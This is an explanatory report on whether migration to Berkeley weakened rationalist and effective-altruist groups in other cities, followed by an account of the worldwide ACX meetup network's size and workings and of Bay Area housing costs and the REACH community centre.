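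His statement that the group was "flourishing like never before" deserves some caution, because he was describing only a few months of his own work. Still, Vancouver is the only one of the four cities whose story was told by someone who had seen all of it. He wrote that members there had never blamed the Bay Area for their troubles, though he thought it had partly caused them.

He had less sympathy for some of the complaints from elsewhere. He wanted to help groups that were tired of losing the people they needed for useful projects, but was not very interested if they only wanted a fairer share of the company and affection that Berkeley enjoyed. He argued that groups had to take more responsibility for giving people reasons to stay.

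### London

Gaensbauer does not discuss London, and nobody in the replies describes people leaving it for Berkeley or says that a group there faltered. The city appears once, when a commenter lists it with Oxford, Cambridge, Seattle, Berlin and Geneva as EA hubs of at least medium size.

The commenter was answering the claim that the movement consisted of one or two very big hubs and many tiny groups struggling to exist. He cited surveys of effective altruists and of Slate Star Codex readers, which showed plenty of cities with mid-sized communities. The person who had made the claim accepted the figures but doubted that they settled the matter, since surveys count everyone who fills in the form, however little else they do. If the most active people had left the mid-sized communities, those communities could keep most of their members and still get much less done.

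For that reason, London's place on the list is weak evidence either way. The city had a good number of effective altruists in 2018, but a survey of this kind could not show whether the people who organised them had left. London did have some protection, because British members, like Canadians, needed a visa to move to Berkeley, and in later years they could join one of the AI safety organisations that opened in London. Without an account from someone who was there, it is unclear whether the London group lost its members to Berkeley.

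### Gaensbauer's second thoughts

In July 2022 Gaensbauer wrote in *Changes in Community Dynamics* that he had changed his mind about much of his earlier post, though he did not retract his account of any of the events in it. He had not organised a rationalist group for a few years and knew little about how people outside the Bay Area now felt, but his impression was that they resented the gathering in Berkeley less. He thought rationalists and effective altruists had come to see AI as so urgent a danger that few wanted to spend effort on spreading the community out, even if they agreed that this would be better.

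People were still moving, but he believed most of them now came through effective altruism, which was much larger than the rationalist community and growing faster. The rationalists had mainly come from other American cities, while effective altruists came from all over the world.

He still worried that the Bay Area would take organisers faster than their groups could replace them. Employers were increasingly likely to hire successful organisers. The Centre for Effective Altruism advertised its grants for local organising as good preparation for other jobs, and noted that many past recipients had gone on to work elsewhere in the movement. This made the grants attractive to organisers, but it also gave groups reason to expect their organisers to leave. The Centre had also spent more than a year trying to help city and national groups keep going when their leaders changed.

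A reader in Philadelphia had argued that people who could stay motivated without ambitious company nearby should remain in other cities, so that those cities would not lose everyone who got things done. After staying, the reader was no longer sure that it helped, a doubt that none of the earlier complaints had raised. Too many meetups had involved someone explaining that free will is an illusion and that trying to fix problems is therefore pointless. The few people in Philadelphia with interesting projects did not seem to be doing much for the rest. The reader was not confident that California would be better, because a friend who had lived there reported meeting people with projects all the time but finding many of the projects "kinda dumb".

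## Did departures to Berkeley cause those groups to decline?

Mowshowitz wrote in 2017 that people moving to Berkeley were devastating the groups they left. This causal claim is true of a group if the people who left would have stayed had Berkeley not attracted them, and if the group would have done better had they stayed. Nobody can observe either condition directly. The next best approach is to compare groups that lost people with groups that didn't, and to look for other causes of decline in the same years.

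The few comparisons available are mixed. Vancouver lost few people to Berkeley and declined anyway, while Melbourne lost a whole generation of members at once and carried on. In Austin, Texas, an organiser left for a job at MIRI and later reported that the meetup was growing and that his successor was running it better than he had. Departures therefore did not always cause a decline and were not the only possible cause, but they may still have made one more likely or more severe, depending on how many people left, how quickly, and what they had been doing for the group.

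### An invented example

Suppose a group has 12 core members, gains three a year, and loses two a year for ordinary reasons such as new jobs and new babies. These numbers are made up. If nobody moves to Berkeley, the group grows by one a year. If three more people leave for Berkeley every year, the group shrinks by two a year and has four members after four years. If six people leave together and nobody follows them, the group is back to 12 in six years.

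| Years later | Nobody moves to Berkeley | Three move every year | Six move once | Six move once, including two of the three organisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 17 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| 6 | 18 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

This group can send one person a year to Berkeley indefinitely without shrinking. It can also survive a single large loss, although six years later it still has 12 members instead of the 18 it would otherwise have had.

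The last column accounts for organisers' work. Newcomers stay because somebody booked a room, announced the evening and talked to them when they arrived. Suppose each of three organisers brings in one new core member a year. If two of those organisers are among the six people who leave, the yearly gain drops from three to one. That no longer covers the usual loss of two a year, so the group shrinks until nobody is left.

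A fixed loss of two members a year is too high for a small group. If a sixth of the members leave each year (two out of 12), a group that loses six people but keeps its organisers returns to 12 in about four years, while the group that loses two organisers stays at six. Under either assumption, the group's future depends on whether someone else takes over as organiser. Ryan took over in New York after Murray left, and the group grew.

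Organisers may be more likely to leave than other members. In *One hub or many*, a LessWrong discussion from October 2020, one commenter argued that the Bay Area differs from other cities in having jobs at organisations close to the community, since plenty of cities have meetups. People who put energy into running meetups elsewhere tend to want those jobs. Another commenter concluded that a group outside the Bay Area needs organisers who don't want such work, enough members to replace those who leave, or similar jobs available locally or remotely.

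By Gaensbauer's figure, Seattle lost at least six people in under two years. That is three or more a year, the same rate as in the second scenario. But Seattle recovered, so it must have started with more members than the invented group or gained them faster.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is probably the best rival explanation, because a group could lose its organisers to it without anyone leaving town. Seattle lost its LessWrong meetup this way for a time, and Vancouver's group lost some members. Gaensbauer wrote in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* that EA had "eaten" rationalist groups elsewhere more thoroughly than it had Berkeley's.

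A commenter in Berkeley said that a group of people working on existential risk also recruited from the Berkeley community, with "some debilitating effects". The commenter had mixed feelings, since existential risk and community-building both need people who get things done. If Berkeley's own community was losing organisers to this work, then people moving away cannot be the whole problem. Mowshowitz partly agreed, complaining that some well-meaning people had no interest in anything that was not directly about existential risk, which left community-building short of resources.

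However, EA money also paid for many of the jobs in the Bay Area. An organiser who switched to EA in 2013 and moved to Berkeley in 2016 would have left the rationalist group three years before leaving the city. Someone counting departures would attribute both losses to Berkeley.

### The decline of LessWrong

LessWrong had supplied the early groups with members, so its decline should have reduced the number of newcomers everywhere. *Data Analysis of LW* (2019), by the site's team, describes "The Great Decline of 2015-2017". Most measures of activity had peaked around 2011, then held steady or fell slowly until 2015. Just before the relaunch in late 2017, practically no new users were commenting. Another post, *LessWrong 2.0*, reported in December 2015 that only seven people had earned more than 100 points from readers' votes in the previous 30 days. In the invented example, a fall in the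 yearly gain from three to one would make the group shrink even if nobody moved to Berkeley.

The dates fit this explanation poorly. According to the reading group's founder, Seattle's community grew during LessWrong's worst years. Vancouver's low morale dates from workshops and visits around 2013, before the site's steepest decline. Groups could also draw members from Slate Star Codex, whose readership did not depend on LessWrong.

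The site's decline was partly connected to the gathering in Berkeley. *LessWrong 2.0* compared the site to a booster rocket that had done its job, because MIRI now had funding and publicity and Yudkowsky could do research instead of writing to attract support. In the replies, a member who by then lived among rationalists said it was easier to raise an idea at a party, or when housemates came downstairs, than to write an essay and have strangers judge it. Readers in other cities could not hear those conversations. If many writers felt the same way, living together deprived distant groups of some of the essays that used to bring them members.

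The discussion that remained online could also put people off. One commenter on *One hub or many* had stayed away from the community for a long time, largely because LessWrong and related blogs were full of oblique references to personal quarrels in Berkeley. The commenter finally visited the nearest group in response to Alexander's call for Slate Star Codex meetups, found the people friendlier and more normal than expected, and now runs a meetup. This is one person's story, but it describes a way that Berkeley could keep people from joining groups elsewhere.

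### MetaMed and ordinary moves

New York also lost members when MetaMed, a medical research company, failed. Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute that became MIRI, had founded it. HealthWorks Collective reported that Thiel had provided $500,000 to start the company, that Tallinn chaired the board, and that Mowshowitz was chief executive of a team of about 20 people. They may not all have been rationalists, but New York's weekly meetups were small, so an employer of that size could make a real difference to the group.

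In 2018, a commenter suggested that New York might keep its members by offering something Berkeley lacked. Mowshowitz replied that trying this and failing was a disaster. His example was MetaMed, which closed in 2015 and had in effect been such an attempt, even if nobody intended it that way.

Constantin, presumably one of the members he had in mind, had been on MetaMed's founding team and was living in Berkeley by 2017. Her move therefore supports both explanations. MetaMed's failure removed a reason to be in New York, and Berkeley offered a community to join. She might have stayed if either had been different, so assigning each a percentage of the blame makes little sense.

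Some local ventures failed for reasons unrelated to Berkeley. The Kernel Project, an attempt to build a rationalist community in Manchester, was already in serious difficulty in 2018. The owner of its shared house later declared the project doomed, saying that housemates had left without notice owing about £3,000 in rent and bills, an amount the housemates disputed.

People in their twenties and thirties also move for ordinary reasons, as one New York member argued against Mowshowitz. Such moves explain a small, steady number of departures, but they should also bring people in, and they should not send so many to one place. The San Francisco Bay Area, however, attracts programmers whether or not they have heard of LessWrong. A participant in *One hub or many* asked whether most rationalists there had moved mainly for the community or for technology or AI jobs. If a programmer would have gone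 to Google anyway, the rationalists in Berkeley didn't cause the departure, though they may have influenced which side of the bay the programmer lived on.

### Losing heart

Discouragement could damage a group even if everyone stayed. Gaensbauer wrote that in Vancouver "we depressed ourselves" by dwelling on how inadequate the group seemed next to Berkeley. When an organiser gives up but stays in the city, as Mowshowitz did in New York, the group loses that person's work, but a count of people who moved would not include that loss.

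Vancouver is a modest test case. Its members' admiration for Berkeley faded after the arguments of 2017, and the group revived within months. Few people had left, and American immigration rules had not become any easier, so neither factor can explain the revival. Either better morale or Gaensbauer's new way of organising meetups, which began at about the same time, can explain it. Departures were therefore at most a small part of Vancouver's trouble, but Berkeley may still have been a large part of it, since the members were comparing themselves with what they had seen there.

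### Could Berkeley run out of recruits?

Gaensbauer's point that Berkeley needed the groups it drew from was also a warning to those who thought the groups existed to supply it with people. If enough groups collapsed at once, Berkeley could no longer replace the people it lost and would start to shrink too. On this view, treating the groups as a supply was unsustainable even as a way to build up Berkeley, whether or not it was fair to them.

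He also feared that AI safety work might then pass out of rationalist hands. When a reader asked what would be wrong with that, Gaensbauer answered that his worry assumed that making AI safe was crucial to reducing existential risk, and that the organisations close to the rationalists had the best record of working on it carefully. Anyone who rejected either assumption could ignore the warning. In another comment under the same post, he softened his prediction, saying that a collapse of the single hub looked quite unlikely for the foreseeable future. He had by then heard of groups doing well in several countries.

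The collapse had not happened by July 2022, when he wrote in *Changes in Community Dynamics* that EA played the larger part in migration to the Bay Area. EA had come to put far more weight on the long-term future, and therefore on AI, which brought the two movements closer together. Berkeley was thus drawing on a much larger population than the rationalist meetups he had worried about in 2018. AI safety work spread well beyond the rationalists in later years, mainly because companies, universities and governments took it up, which is quite different from the failure he had predicted.

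His new explanation fits the years after 2018 better than the years before, and it doesn't explain why the New York group shrank earlier in the decade. His arithmetic still applied, since EA's supply of recruits could fail in the same way, but people in EA were now watching for it. That May, an article criticising the movement's aggressive recruitment had been well received on the EA Forum.

A community builder in Hungary, replying to *Small EA Groups and Invisible Impact*, said they were probably less worried about "EA brain drain" than most organisers outside the big hubs. They thought members should decide for themselves where to live, and did not want to nudge them either way.

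### Evidence that could settle it

*One hub or many* asks whether anyone has modelled the trade-off between gathering the best people in one place and keeping other groups alive, with a link to Gaensbauer's post added later. That post contains stories and an argument about rates, but doesn't measure those rates.

If organisers kept records, a researcher could start with each group's monthly attendance, the names of its organisers, and the date and destination of every departure. A decline that began before the first departures would be evidence against Berkeley as the cause. If attendance fell after organisers left but not after other regulars did, that would support the mechanism in the invented example. The old meetup listings on LessWrong are a poor substitute, because a group could disappear from the site while it was still meeting. *LessWrong 2.0* noted that groups had moved to other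 channels, such as Austin's email list.

Surveys could cover the rest. EA surveys already ask about group membership. *Most people interested in EA are not joining local EA groups* reports that in 2020, 69% of highly engaged respondents belonged to a local group, compared with 31% of less engaged respondents. Those figures do not show who had moved. A useful survey would ask people in the Bay Area where they lived before, whether they had organised anything there, who took over, and whether they would have come for work anyway. It would also need answers from the people they left behind, because those who moved are poorly placed to know what happened after they left.

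Even with good records, it would be hard to tell whether a departure caused a group's decline, because ambitious organisers may be more likely to move when their group is already failing. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing the groups of organisers who won the US visa lottery with the groups of those who lost. In the mid-2010s, the United States used a lottery for its main skilled-work visa when employers applied for more than the yearly limit, so chance decided which of those recruits could come. However, probably too few organisers entered the lottery to reveal anything but a very large effect.

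## How does the worldwide meetup network work, and how large is it?

Scott Alexander's list of meetups, published on his blogs since 2017, is the closest thing to a continuous record of local groups. It starts too late to include most of the departures organisers complained about, and it counts meetups, which are much easier to start than groups. But it covers far more places than anyone's memory does.

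### How a local group runs

Any reader can start a meetup by choosing a place and time and telling other readers. In Slate Star Codex's *Meetups Everywhere 2019* (2019), Alexander asked for hosts and described the job as picking a coffee shop you like and sending him the address and time. He thought it would be silly for a city to go without a meetup because everyone felt too awkward to volunteer.

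Readers find meetups through the Astral Codex Ten blog, an event page on LessWrong, or whichever mailing list or chat group the organiser uses. The entries in the blog's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) point to Facebook, Discord, WhatsApp, Telegram and several other services, which makes groups hard to find and count. In New York, Tristan H wanted a tool that would post one announcement to a website, a mailing list, LessWrong and meetup.com at once.

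People at the meetups mostly talk. At the first worldwide round in 2017, according to *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere*, they usually split into groups of about seven and discussed the blog, AI, existential risk, politics, books and programming for between one and a half and six hours. Groups that meet regularly tend to add some structure. In the comments on Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective* (2019), one member described a Stockholm group that starts from a well-regarded article, and another described a Chicago group that sets several readings and opens with a hard question. DC ACX and Rationality Meetups (2026) advertised a discussion near Washington about bureaucracy, and *San Francisco ACX Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) invited people to give short, informal talks. Copenhagen's theme that spring was existential risk from AI. An organiser in the southern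 Bay Area preferred no programme, since set reading would make the meetup less appealing.

Attending costs little. Groups meet in parks, cafés, pubs and members' homes. According to *May Social Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026), Chicago's group was meeting in a gym that a member owns, the same one it had used in 2019. Some hosts pay for their guests. One in Jos, Nigeria, offered to cover everyone's entry to a wildlife park and provide food.

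### Meetups Everywhere

In April 2016, Alexander used Slate Star Codex to announce four meetups planned for his visit to the Bay Area, the first at CFAR's office in Berkeley. The worldwide rounds, known as Meetups Everywhere, began in 2017. He ran them because many readers were vaguely interested in meetups but would not try one until he made a fuss about it.

At first there was at most one round of meetups a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Spring Meetups In Seventy Cities* announced a second round for 2022, explaining that people who go to a meetup only once or twice a year want to go when the others do. A well-advertised date gives them a Schelling point, an obvious choice they can all pick without consulting each other.

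Each round starts with a form for volunteer hosts. Astral Codex Ten's *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* (2026) asked volunteers to choose a place and date by 26 March. It also asked how excited they were about hosting, to help choose between volunteers in the same city. In 2019, Alexander gave priority to people with experience and especially to existing groups. Astral Codex Ten's *Fall Meetups Everywhere* allows about a day between the deadline and the published list, then two months for the meetups. The LessWrong team creates event pages for hosts who have not made their own.

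One person handles most of the central work. In 2019 it was Mingyuan, who later estimated the size of the Bay Area community. Skyler of the Boston group had taken over as Meetups Czar by the end of January 2023, according to Scene Wiki's *Skyler*, an entry in an index of the blog's archive. In the Astral Codex Ten comments in spring 2026, Skyler described the job as keeping the spreadsheets, reimbursing groups that need it, advising organisers, and dealing with complaints too serious for a local organiser. The money covers things like name tags, food and drinks, according to Astral Codex Ten's information for volunteers. Skyler also keeps a sheet of past attendance so new hosts can see whether anyone came last time. This covers much of what a reader of Gaensbauer's post asked for in 2018.

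The publicity brings people in, at least for one meeting. Alexander estimated that the 2019 meetups drew 2.3 times the usual attendance in their cities. The figure was 6.1 times where he came in person and 1.6 times elsewhere. At the 40 meetups with data, the number of new people who signed up for a mailing list averaged 77% of the group's previous regular attendance. He found that implausibly large and did not know how many would return. The little evidence available suggests that few do. After the 2017 round, two established groups tracked their newcomers, and at most 17% came to the next meeting.

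During the 2019 round, Alexander toured about a dozen American cities with Buck Shlegeris and a few other effective altruists from the Bay Area. Alexander wrote openly that they wanted to tell people about effective altruism and perhaps nudge them into the "recruiting pipeline" for its organisations. Local organisers might not have welcomed this, because the same meetup could bring a group new members and introduce its ablest ones to employers elsewhere. Alexander did not report how many people changed jobs or moved as a result.

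### Cities per round

The number of cities doubled between 2018 and 2021, despite the pandemic and Alexander closing one blog and opening another. In Astral Codex Ten's *(Outdoor, Careful) Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021), he asked hosts to meet outside and asked that only vaccinated readers attend. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021), hosts still volunteered in 170 cities, including Lusk, Wyoming, a town of 1,526 people.

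Autumn rounds have stayed near that level. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2023* (2023) lists slightly more cities, and *Meetups Everywhere 2024* (2024) lists almost the same number. Spring rounds were less than half that size until 2025, when the total jumped from just over 80 in *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2024* (2024) to more than 180 in *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2025* (2025). The network itself can't have grown that much, since the autumn round in between had 171. More autumn hosts probably began signing up for spring as well.

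After that the counts become less informative. "Over a hundred and eighty" appears in the spring 2025 post, in Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2025* (2025), in the spring 2026 post, and again in the latest announcement, by Skyler (2026), in *Meetups Everywhere 2026*. The same phrase four times running could hide a rise or fall of ten or more cities. The autumn 2025 total was probably between 180 and 200. That October Raemon, in *Meetup Month*, was promoting local gatherings on LessWrong, and the person handling late entries replied that it seemed a good excuse to try to get to two hundred. (Raemon is Raymond Arnold, formerly of the New York group.)

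| Round | Cities | Reported attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2017 | 65 (meetups held) | mean of 16.7 at 43 meetups | *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere* |
| Autumn 2018 | 85, and one ship | | Slate Star Codex |
| Autumn 2019 | 111 | 1,476 in all; 81 meetups confirmed | Slate Star Codex |
| Autumn 2021 | 170 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| Spring 2022 | 70 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| Autumn 2023 | 183 | | Astral Codex Ten |
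| Spring 2024 | over 80 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| Autumn 2024 | 171 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| Spring 2025 | over 180 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| Autumn 2025 | over 180 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| Spring 2026 | over 180 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| Autumn 2026 | over 180 (planned) | | Skyler |

The table has no counts for the autumn 2022 and spring 2023 rounds. Unlike most of the other rows, the first counts meetups that took place. The original 2017 list had 69 cities, but nine of them held no meetup, and five unlisted cities held one.

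### A listing is not a standing group

Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups 2019* (2019) reports that at least a dozen cities, including Manchester, home of the Kernel Project, had no host. Mingyuan suspected that readers lived in these cities, so she chose a time and place for each meetup, usually a coffee shop, and suggested that attendees wear something blue. Of the 111 meetups on the list, organisers confirmed that 81 had happened, and Alexander did not know what happened to the other 30. The 81 include one in Montreal that nobody attended and one in Medellín, Colombia, that only the host attended. Another reader contacted the Medellín host a couple of weeks later.

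Alexander named Baghdad first when he described the reach of the 2023 and 2024 meetup rounds. In spring 2026, the Baghdad host asked readers to write beforehand, after trying to hold the meetup a few times without anyone coming. The Beijing host that spring had "zero idea" whether the city had any other readers.

The lists also leave out some active groups. In August 2025, Logan (2025) told members in North Carolina's Research Triangle, in *Meetups Everywhere 2025*, that a clerical error had kept their group off the list, although it had weekly and monthly meetups. San Francisco was missing in spring 2026 because its organisers had not sent in the form. Skyler had looked for the group on a mailing list it no longer used, and a member objected that the group had not missed a month in years. Columbus was missing because an organiser there had filled in the form too late, and another reader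 remarked that Ohio used to have several meetups and now had none.

Skyler counted 31 US states in the spring 2026 round and thought that a little over 20 of them had meetups more often than twice a year. This suggests that about two thirds of the states had at least one group that met between rounds, though Skyler warned that the count could miss people who organise through private chats.

A popular writer with willing readers can produce a long list of meetups in a couple of months, even without any standing groups. Escaping Flatland (2026), another writer's blog, arranged meetups in 47 cities in 22 countries on its first attempt, more countries than Slate Star Codex had in 2017.

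The 2019 round is the best guide to how many people the network reaches. A typical meetup then had fewer than ten people, but Boston had 140, New York 120 and Berkeley 105. Without those three, the average was about 14. If the 180 meetups planned for autumn 2026 have the same average, and between 73% (the confirmed share in 2019) and all of them take place, about 1,900 to 2,600 people will attend. The true number may be lower, because Alexander's presence also raised attendance at some of the other 2019 meetups. The estimate is perhaps four or five times the size of the whole Bay Area community before the pandemic, but many attendees will spend one afternoon with people they have never met.

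### Did groups outside Berkeley shrink?

Local groups outside Berkeley, taken together, did not collapse, at least after 2017. People kept moving to Berkeley, but the number of cities with a meetup rose and then held steady. Although the list of meetups is imprecise, it would probably have shown a general collapse of the kind that worried Gaensbauer in 2018.

Before 2017, Melbourne's group had already lost a generation of members, and New York's had collapsed for the first time. The first round of meetups gives only limited evidence of which groups remained. Existing rationalist groups hosted about 13 of the 65 meetups, although nearly all those cities had at least ten readers who had expressed interest. Older groups may have disappeared from some of the other cities, but many of those cities may never have had one, and some groups may have ignored the invitation, since half of the readers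 in Alexander's 2017 survey explicitly did not identify with LessWrong.

The total can also stay steady while local groups decline a good deal. If the people who ran a city's reading group and shared houses leave, the city stays on the list as long as a newcomer hosts a picnic every September.

Seattle seems to have recovered well. After his 2019 tour, Alexander wrote that most meetups felt somewhat superficial, but that the communities in the Bay Area and Seattle had shown him more was possible. He lived in the Bay Area and had no obvious reason to flatter Seattle. In New York, 120 people came that year, at least eight times as many as attended the city's weekly meetups in late 2017, though they had come to meet a famous writer. Melbourne's group met at the Queensberry Hotel in 2019 and has announced a meetup there for November 2026.

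Brisbane's group had once met monthly but by 2022 met only for these rounds, its organiser wrote in *Meetups Everywhere 2022*. In autumn 2026 a different host is holding the meetup jointly with the city's EA and AI safety groups. The listings don't show whether this is the old group recovering or a new one in its place. *Meetups Everywhere 2022* records that Cape Town's group stopped during the pandemic and was getting "back in the swing of things" in 2022. In Hobart, Tasmania, the local EA group grew out of an ACX meetup.

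None of these entries mentions Berkeley. The only direct reference is in a spring 2026 comment, where a reader recalled running a meetup in Ohio more than a decade earlier and then moving to the Bay Area. The same thread includes the remark "Probably many such cases", which is plausible but gives no number.

The 2017 reader survey helps to explain why some cities could absorb losses better than others. A commenter on the 2019 call for hosts used it to work out how many people per 100,000 had expressed interest in a meetup. Oxford came first, with 7.4, followed by Cambridge in England and Ann Arbor, Michigan. San Francisco had 4.0, Seattle 2.8, New York 1.0, Vancouver 0.9 and Melbourne 0.6. Multiplying by the approximate populations of the metropolitan areas gives the number of interested readers:

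| Metropolitan area | Per 100,000 | Approximate population | Interested readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.98 | 20 million | 200 |
| San Francisco, with Berkeley and Oakland | 4.0 | 4.7 million | 190 |
| Seattle | 2.82 | 3.9 million | 110 |
| Melbourne | 0.59 | 4.9 million | 30 |
| Vancouver | 0.93 | 2.5 million | 25 |

Years after its early leaders left, New York still had about as many interested readers as the area around Berkeley, so it had plenty of people who might take over as organiser, while Vancouver did not. Alexander expected about a quarter of interested readers to turn up, and in 2017 about half did. At those rates, a Vancouver meetup would draw 6 to 12 people. The figures cover only readers of one blog who answered a survey and wanted a meetup, so they understate the number of readers and overstate the number of committed rationalists.

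### When the organiser leaves

Some groups have replaced their organisers. Brisbane, Canberra, Auckland, Bangalore, Pune, Cape Town and New York had different hosts in 2019 and 2026. Brussels and Singapore had no host in 2019 but had found one by 2026. Copenhagen, Helsinki and Baltimore kept the same contact throughout, so they have not yet had to find a replacement. A new name does not prove a handover, since a group can lapse for years before a stranger starts another.

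Skyler wrote that a few groups began when a reader hosted a meetup in a city they were visiting, and the locals who came kept it going.

The 2026 instructions to hosts contain no advice on succession, but some of them would help with it: collecting names and email addresses in a shared form or spreadsheet, and arranging the next meetup while people are still at the first. A group can survive an organiser who leaves without warning if its members can reach one another, but probably not if only the organiser has the addresses. Skyler also offers to add co-organisers to a meetup's LessWrong page.

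Experienced members gave more weight to habit. One commenter in 2019 had seen a group grow quickly after it started meeting twice a week instead of once, because people got to know each other and could make at least one of the evenings. The same commenter warned that people stay away when they fear finding only one or two others there, which makes the fear come true. Another commenter thought twice a week was too much for most people and recommended a consistent schedule, enough regulars and an organised activity. An organiser had pointed out in 2017 that when a group meets often, the most devoted members come to every meeting and form a circle that newcomers find hard to enter.

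Alexander was most struck by group houses. Cities with one had noticeably stronger communities than cities without, even where both had good meetups. People in one city were mourning the loss of their main house and what they used to do there. A house gives a group a venue and several people who are always around, so the group depends less on any one person. But a house is hard to replace. One commenter explained that people with money often prefer a place of their own, except in cities where rents are so high that even the well-off share, while people without money struggle to pay for a large house.

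Finding a successor may mainly require asking for one. When Alexander asked for a volunteer in a city with no regular group, a woman usually came forward, although most readers are men. He took this to mean that groups lacked social initiative rather than interested people. The commenter who wrote about houses had organised groups before and agreed, saying that people who enjoy bringing others together often think it presumptuous to put themselves in charge but are delighted to be asked.

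Groups can also gain an organiser from another city. New York's entry for April 2026, reproduced on Scene Wiki, lists Robi Rahman as the contact. In 2019 a commenter called robirahman, presumably the same person, was running the meetups in Washington. Washington still had regular meetups in 2026.

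## Could people who moved to Berkeley afford it and find support there?

People on a non-profit salary could usually afford to live in Berkeley if they shared a house, but many could not if they lived alone. Newcomers therefore needed to know someone with a spare room, but the community did most of its socialising in private homes.

### Rents and salaries

Every year the US Department of Housing and Urban Development estimates the cost of renting a modest home, including utilities. Its "fair market rent" is the 40th percentile, so about four in ten recent renters pay less. These are its figures for one bedroom, to the nearest hundred dollars:

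| Year | Oakland area, including Berkeley | San Francisco area |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1,300 a month | $1,600 a month |
| 2020 | $1,800 a month | $2,700 a month |
| 2024 | $2,100 a month | $2,800 a month |

The department's estimates lag behind market rents. It raised the Oakland figure by about a third between 2015 and 2016 after a survey of tenants, so people who arrived in 2015 probably faced rents well above $1,300.

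Homes are scarce because for decades the Bay Area added jobs much faster than housing. Water and hills limit where anyone can build, and most cities reserved much of the remaining land for detached houses. Neighbours can also delay a project for years through hearings and lawsuits.

In 2025, advertised rents rose faster in San Francisco than in almost any other large American city. AI companies hiring well-paid staff there probably contributed, as many people in the property business believed, but other employers were also calling staff back to their offices, few new buildings were opening, and rents were still recovering from a steep fall in 2020. The pressure on rents probably didn't ease in 2026. It was probably weaker in Berkeley, since the largest AI companies are across the bay and many new apartments had recently opened in Berkeley and Oakland.

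Members said in 2020 that they paid much less than the official figures. One put a place in a Berkeley group house at about $1,000 a month. Another had lived in North Oakland for six years, mostly in group houses or with a partner, and had paid more than $1,000 a month in only one of them. These accounts come from people who had managed to stay, and people who had left because of the rents were less likely to be in the conversation.

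In 2020, a single person earning $60,000 kept about $3,850 a month after tax, and one earning $40,000 kept about $2,700. The lower salary is close to what Salamon earned at MIRI around 2011, adjusted for inflation. The table gives a rough budget, showing what remained each month after rent and a guessed $1,500 for everything else.

| Home | Monthly rent | Left over on $40,000 | Left over on $60,000 |
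|---|---|---|---|
| Room in a group house | $1,000 | $200 | $1,350 |
| One bedroom, Berkeley or Oakland | $1,800 | −$600 | $550 |
| One bedroom, San Francisco | $2,700 | −$1,500 | −$350 |

Someone earning $40,000 could live in Berkeley only by sharing a home. For someone earning $60,000, sharing saved $9,600 a year, which would have taken a raise of about $16,000 before tax to match. Group houses therefore reduced the salaries the non-profits needed to offer.

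Rent control made it more valuable to know people already living in Berkeley. The city limits yearly rent increases in many older buildings, but state law lets landlords charge the market rent once the original tenants have left. A newcomer who joined a house with a long-standing tenant could share an old, low rent instead of paying the market rent on a new lease.

### The haven and its front door

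Constantin's August 2017 essay, which set off the argument about recruitment, was largely about what members of the community could expect from one another. She listed what they had built or begun: shared houses, a plan for several households to build homes together, an early idea for a centre where children would direct their own learning, and the beginnings of mutual aid and ways to settle disputes. She thought that within ten years the community might be able to take care of its members.

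She distinguished this from a shared purpose in the outside world because the two need opposite rules. A company has to turn away people who can't do the job, while a neighbourhood exists for the people who already live in it and cannot replace them with better ones. An AI research group should therefore look for the strongest computer scientists anywhere, and gains nothing from drawing mainly on one circle of friends. The research also doesn't help the friends with babysitting or quarrels between housemates. She conceded that the haven could not include everyone, partly because of the cost of living there.

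Constantin had friends living on her street, while Sarah Spikes heard from newcomers, who wrote to her after finding the community's website. Spikes, commenting as stardust, had told Gaensbauer that the thriving Berkeley he described existed only at workshops. In *Reflections on Berkeley REACH* (2018), she says that many members, herself included, felt lonely, depressed or anxious, and that people had been raising this in public since at least 2014. She had to tell newcomers that most of the interesting conversations happened at private events she couldn't invite them to. She offered to meet them so that she could vouch for them, but few accepted, and she generally never heard from the others again.

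One Berkeley member explained that events and friendships were already full, so a new person could get in only when someone else dropped out. Another person, who had not felt welcome, wondered whether people in Berkeley were half-consciously keeping the community's numbers down. The lack of room is enough to explain why newcomers were left out, even if nobody was unkind. A host who has 60 friends but room for only 20 guests will leave out most of those friends and is unlikely to invite a stranger.

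Raymond Arnold already had several friends in the Bay Area when he moved, an advantage most newcomers lacked. But he wrote in *Thoughts on the REACH Patreon* that Berkeley's community, with a few hundred members to New York's 30 or so, did not feel like home until months later, when he attended a weekly meetup at Spikes's new community centre.

### REACH

The centre was the Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub, or REACH. Spikes had first thought of buying a disused church. In February 2018 she started a weekly EA meetup at CFAR's office, where guests had to get past a gate that was sometimes locked, a locked door and a locked lift. In March she used her own money to rent the lowest floor of a group house for $4,500, and spent about $1,000 more setting it up.

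She applied for a community-building grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism, where she had worked as a software developer until that February. The Centre turned her down at the start of April, and she paid that month's rent herself too. By then she had put in about $10,000.

The Centre does not seem to have published its own account of the decision. According to Spikes, it said that her group was too new to have a track record and that she had not clearly defined success or failure. Several of her former colleagues had liked the idea, but the Centre saw its job as coordinating the worldwide community, and a building in one city did not fit that job.

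The refusal prompted the blogger Benjamin Hoffman to argue in *Humans need places* that anyone who had supported recruiting people into the community had a duty to give matching support to their care once they came. People who could not afford to do that, he wrote, "can't afford to recruit them". He exempted those who did not have enough for themselves, but said everyone else should work out, at least roughly, how to divide their giving between direct good works, recruitment and care. Without such care, he thought, Berkeley would draw people in and burn them out.

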